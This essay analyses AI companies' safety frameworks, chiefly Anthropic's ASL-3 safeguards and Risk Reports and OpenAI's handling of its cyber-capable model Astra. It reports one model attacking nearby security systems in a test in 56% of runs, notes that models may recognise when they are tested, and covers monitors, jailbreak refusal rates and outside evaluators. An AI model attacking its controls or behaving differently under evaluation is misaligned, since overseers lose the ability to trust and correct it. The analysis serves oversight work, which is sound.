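Anthropic's 2023 policy tied its capability thresholds to increasingly strict sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in when it knew more. The ASL-3 rules for released models mainly concern chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with fairly modest resources and expertise.

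In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model required them. In its uplift trial, Opus 4 had come close to the limit Anthropic considered acceptable but had not passed it. The main safeguards for users were classifiers, programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous content.

This decision was easy under the 2% rule. Anthropic already knew what the safeguards were, could build them alone, and later said in its policy review that they came at reasonable cost (Anthropic, 2026). An unnecessary classifier also does little lasting damage because a company can loosen it or switch it off, whereas nobody can withdraw a pathogen recipe once a user has it.

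Anthropic used its thresholds to govern its own releases, but it also hoped that when a model crossed one, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026 it reported that this had mostly failed. Several models had clearly approached a threshold, but Anthropic could not tell whether they had passed it. That uncertainty was reason enough for Anthropic to protect its own models, but it made "a weak external case" for asking others to do the same.

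Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity", and its example is the quick biology tests that its models now mostly pass. A test loses its value when harmless and dangerous models both pass it. Suppose 95% of dangerous models pass, and 90% of harmless ones do too. A developer that saw a 10% chance that its model was dangerous before the test should raise that estimate only to 10.5% after a pass, however many questions the test contained.

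A developer that releases models every few months may spend most of its time unsure about the latest one, because laboratory trials finish too late to help.

The next levels posed a harder problem because Anthropic's earlier policy laid out protections that the company now thought might be impossible to build alone. It cited, as an example, a RAND report on protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers, which judged that level of security "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Under the old rules, Anthropic might one day have had to choose between stopping because of a suspected risk and breaking its own policy. It could have avoided this choice by defining the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

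Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals against which the company will grade its own progress. Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must explain how a model's capabilities, the threat models and the safeguards fit together, assess the overall risk, and disclose where Anthropic's protections fall short of its recommendations for the industry.

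A Risk Report suits inconclusive evidence better than a threshold does, because it lets Anthropic say how likely and how serious a danger is without declaring it present or absent. But the new goals bind Anthropic less. Anthropic says they are not "hard commitments", and it has promised only to disclose when it misses one. It also concluded that the old policy had worked partly because it made safeguards a condition of launching a model. Public goals may put less pressure on a team that is about to miss a release date.

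### How OpenAI decided about Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it said so the next day. On 1 September, less than four weeks later, it declared that Astra had reached the threshold.

In between, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens.

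Twenty items are too few to measure a success rate precisely; at a score near 50%, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points. Both tests also used known flaws, while OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on finding unknown ones or planning new kinds of attack. Even a perfect score with no contamination would therefore not have shown whether the model met that definition.

The better evidence appeared by accident, when Astra found and used two flaws during the new test that nobody had reported. Astra therefore can't have memorised them. OpenAI also had experts lead attempts to attack a well-defended web browser and a well-defended operating system. In each case, Astra found unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack.

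A few successes like these can show more than hundreds of failures, because they prove that the model can do the task. After the 300 failures needed to rule out a 1% success rate, the model might still succeed with better prompts and tools. Testing can therefore reveal suddenly that a model is over a threshold, but it builds evidence that the model is below one only slowly, and that evidence is never complete.

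The threshold requires success against "many" critical systems "without human intervention". OpenAI's announcement describes attacks on one browser and one operating system, in expert-led assessments. In its plainer explanation of the threshold, OpenAI wrote that Astra could work "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker condition. An evaluator who insisted on the exact wording might have kept Astra in the "not ruled out" category. OpenAI sensibly chose the more cautious reading, because a model that can break into a well-defended browser can threaten the very large number of machines that run it.

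### The rule to halt development

OpenAI's 2025 rule for a Critical model was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

There is no public sign that OpenAI revised the framework first. On 18 August it still wrote about the revision in the future tense. By then, Constantin reports, the company had said that the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September, it quoted the old threshold and linked to the April 2025 framework. It released Astra two days later. On 28 September it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI had stated an expectation, not a promise, but it had given readers reason to think that it would have rules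 for a Critical model before it had such a model.

OpenAI also halted only part of Astra's development. On 7 August it paused the work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place. By 18 August some training and evaluation met the new requirements and was going ahead, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement-learning run for future versions of Astra. In its September announcement it said it had delayed "parts" of Astra's development.

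OpenAI's leaders told reporters that the company had followed its procedure. One argument for this is that the rule applies once a model has reached Critical, and OpenAI did not make that finding until 1 September. In the same announcement, it said that its safeguards were now sufficient for release. On this reading, OpenAI never had a Critical model without adequate safeguards.

That argument is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's practice. If a model counts as over the threshold when OpenAI can't rule out that it is, the rule applied from 7 August. The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical. If the rule applied only after a company had confirmed that a model was over the threshold, the company would have a reason to delay finding out.

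A better defence is that a complete halt could have delayed the safeguards. Engineers can't check whether a monitor catches a model's misbehaviour without running the model, and OpenAI prioritised safety and alignment work when it moved jobs into the more secure environment. This justifies some use of Astra in August, but it doesn't obviously justify restarting the large training run, for which OpenAI has to rely on the new controls being good enough.

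Whether OpenAI's measures were good enough depends on what it had specified. By September it had described many measures, including isolated computing environments, encryption of the model's weights, and monitors that can stop a task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), versions of Astra also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them as coding agents, and at first staff could use them only under restrictions. But listing measures does not set a standard for how well each one has to work.

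OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement does not state what rate would have been too low. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried eight would have about an even chance of getting past the refusals. Real attackers also face classifiers, account checks and bans, so this calculation doesn't show that the whole system is weak. But the refusal rate alone is not enough to judge the claim that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

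The evidence on Astra's own behaviour has a similar gap. OpenAI built a test in which a model could attack nearby security systems instead of doing an assigned task that was extremely hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. It also noted that models may recognise when they are being tested.

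OpenAI therefore followed its rule only if "halt" can mean pausing the work that lacks new controls and "specified" can mean described in announcements. Its actions in August were substantial and took time and money. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had objected in 2025 that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't state how much assurance its safeguards must provide, and the first Critical model illustrated that problem in practice.

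### Who makes the judgement

OpenAI uses holistic judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Astra shows why a fixed rule might do worse. A rule that declared a model Critical if it scored 100% on ExploitBench would have relied on a score that OpenAI itself did not trust. Human judges could ask for a better test and consider two discoveries that the test was not designed to measure.

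The same freedom lets a company explain away a result it doesn't like. OpenAI writes the threshold, picks the tests, decides what they mean and earns the revenue from a release. Even honest staff can bias the decision by looking harder for flaws in a bad result than in a good one. California goes further in its lawsuit and alleges that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's handling of Astra is some evidence against these concerns, since the company announced an inconvenient finding that outsiders could not have made.

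Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if it thinks a release warrants it and suitable ones are available. The Safety Advisory Group can also choose to ask independent experts for an opinion. The group's own role is now a little unclear, because under the framework it reviews every covered model, while OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. That could be loose wording in a blog post, though one would expect OpenAI to be precise on this point.

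Anthropic's version 3 policy requires outside review of its Risk Reports in certain circumstances. The reviewers must know AI safety research well and have no major conflicts of interest. They see the report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment of Anthropic's reasoning. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and none of its models had triggered the requirement when it announced the policy.

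After the break-in at Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another organisation investigated OpenAI. They had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

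The agreements that followed on 16 November are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, and each has a different job:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models work against their own controls.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, and may later test its monitors.
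- **Transluce** will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the outside assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Apollo Research's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

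Some terms protect the assessors' independence. Apollo Research may explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but cannot ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. If an OpenAI employee tells the evaluators something important, the evaluators can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, the evaluators can say so. Readers would then at least know that something was missing, which they could not tell from the 2025 system cards.

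When evidence is inconclusive, the larger gap is in what the four organisations examine. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Their assignments also don't include deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Transluce may come closest in early 2027, because OpenAI intends to show it how test results affect release decisions. If assessors had been checking OpenAI's commitments in August 2026, they could have said whether its partial halt satisfied its rule.

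Outsiders can also assess companies' written frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. They measure what a company has written, so a company could raise its score by promising more and then ignoring those promises. Companies also score higher for setting numerical limits on risk, though not everyone thinks developers can set meaningful ones yet. But when a framework gives little guidance on how much risk is acceptable, the people applying it have to decide for themselves, often shortly before a launch.

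### How much proof to ask for

People who accept all these facts still disagree about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong proof of a danger before regulating can delay protection and lead governments to neglect some risks. They would start with rules that require companies to produce evidence.

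Their argument is strongest when the company that a rule would burden also holds the evidence for it. Outsiders could not have shown in August 2026 that Astra could break into a hardened browser, because they did not have Astra. A regulator that required independent proof would have had to wait until the model was released or had caused harm.

Acting on suspicion also has drawbacks, including for people trying to prevent harm. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would block some legitimate work by businesses and public agencies trying to fix weaknesses in their systems. If attackers soon get similar abilities elsewhere, delaying those fixes could leave everyone less safe. OpenAI's new monitoring also uses extra computing equal to roughly 20% of what it monitors, and it may interrupt long tasks that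 have nothing to do with hacking.

A second problem is that the thresholds may lose their meaning. If a developer repeatedly announces that it can't rule out a danger and nothing happens, people may stop listening, which would often be a mistake. Suppose five models each have an independent 10% chance of being dangerous. The 2% rule calls for safeguards on all five, yet there is a 59% chance that none of them needs any. A good policy would usually produce a run of false alarms, but that is hard to explain to customers whose work the safeguards have repeatedly blocked.

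Anthropic's experience supports both sides. It had safeguards on Opus 4 in time because it did not wait for proof, but the lack of proof also meant it could not persuade the rest of the industry that such safeguards were necessary. A company can reasonably act alone at a 2% or 10% chance of danger, but a government that wants to restrict every company will probably need stronger evidence, especially if the measure is expensive or hard to reverse.

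OpenAI has since moved towards putting the burden of proof on developers. In September it argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its later proposal for shared capability thresholds would put a similar burden on every developer. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company wanted common standards partly so that cautious developers would not lose out to competitors. OpenAI said its own pause in September had hurt its competitive position.

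Developers should bear this burden because they have the models, the computing power and the test results. But placing it on them changes the question from whether a model is dangerous to whether its safeguards are sufficient. The evidence on safeguards is no more conclusive, so someone still has to decide whether refusing 91.5% of jailbreaks is enough.

Developers could make their precautions easier to trust by treating "not ruled out" as a temporary finding. When a company adds safeguards because it can't rule out a risk, it could publish the evidence it still needs, the results that would let it remove the safeguards, and a date for the next decision. For Opus 4, the missing evidence might have been a laboratory trial large enough to rule out a stated amount of uplift. If the date passed without an answer, the safeguards would stay, and the company would have to explain publicly why it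 still couldn't rule out the risk.
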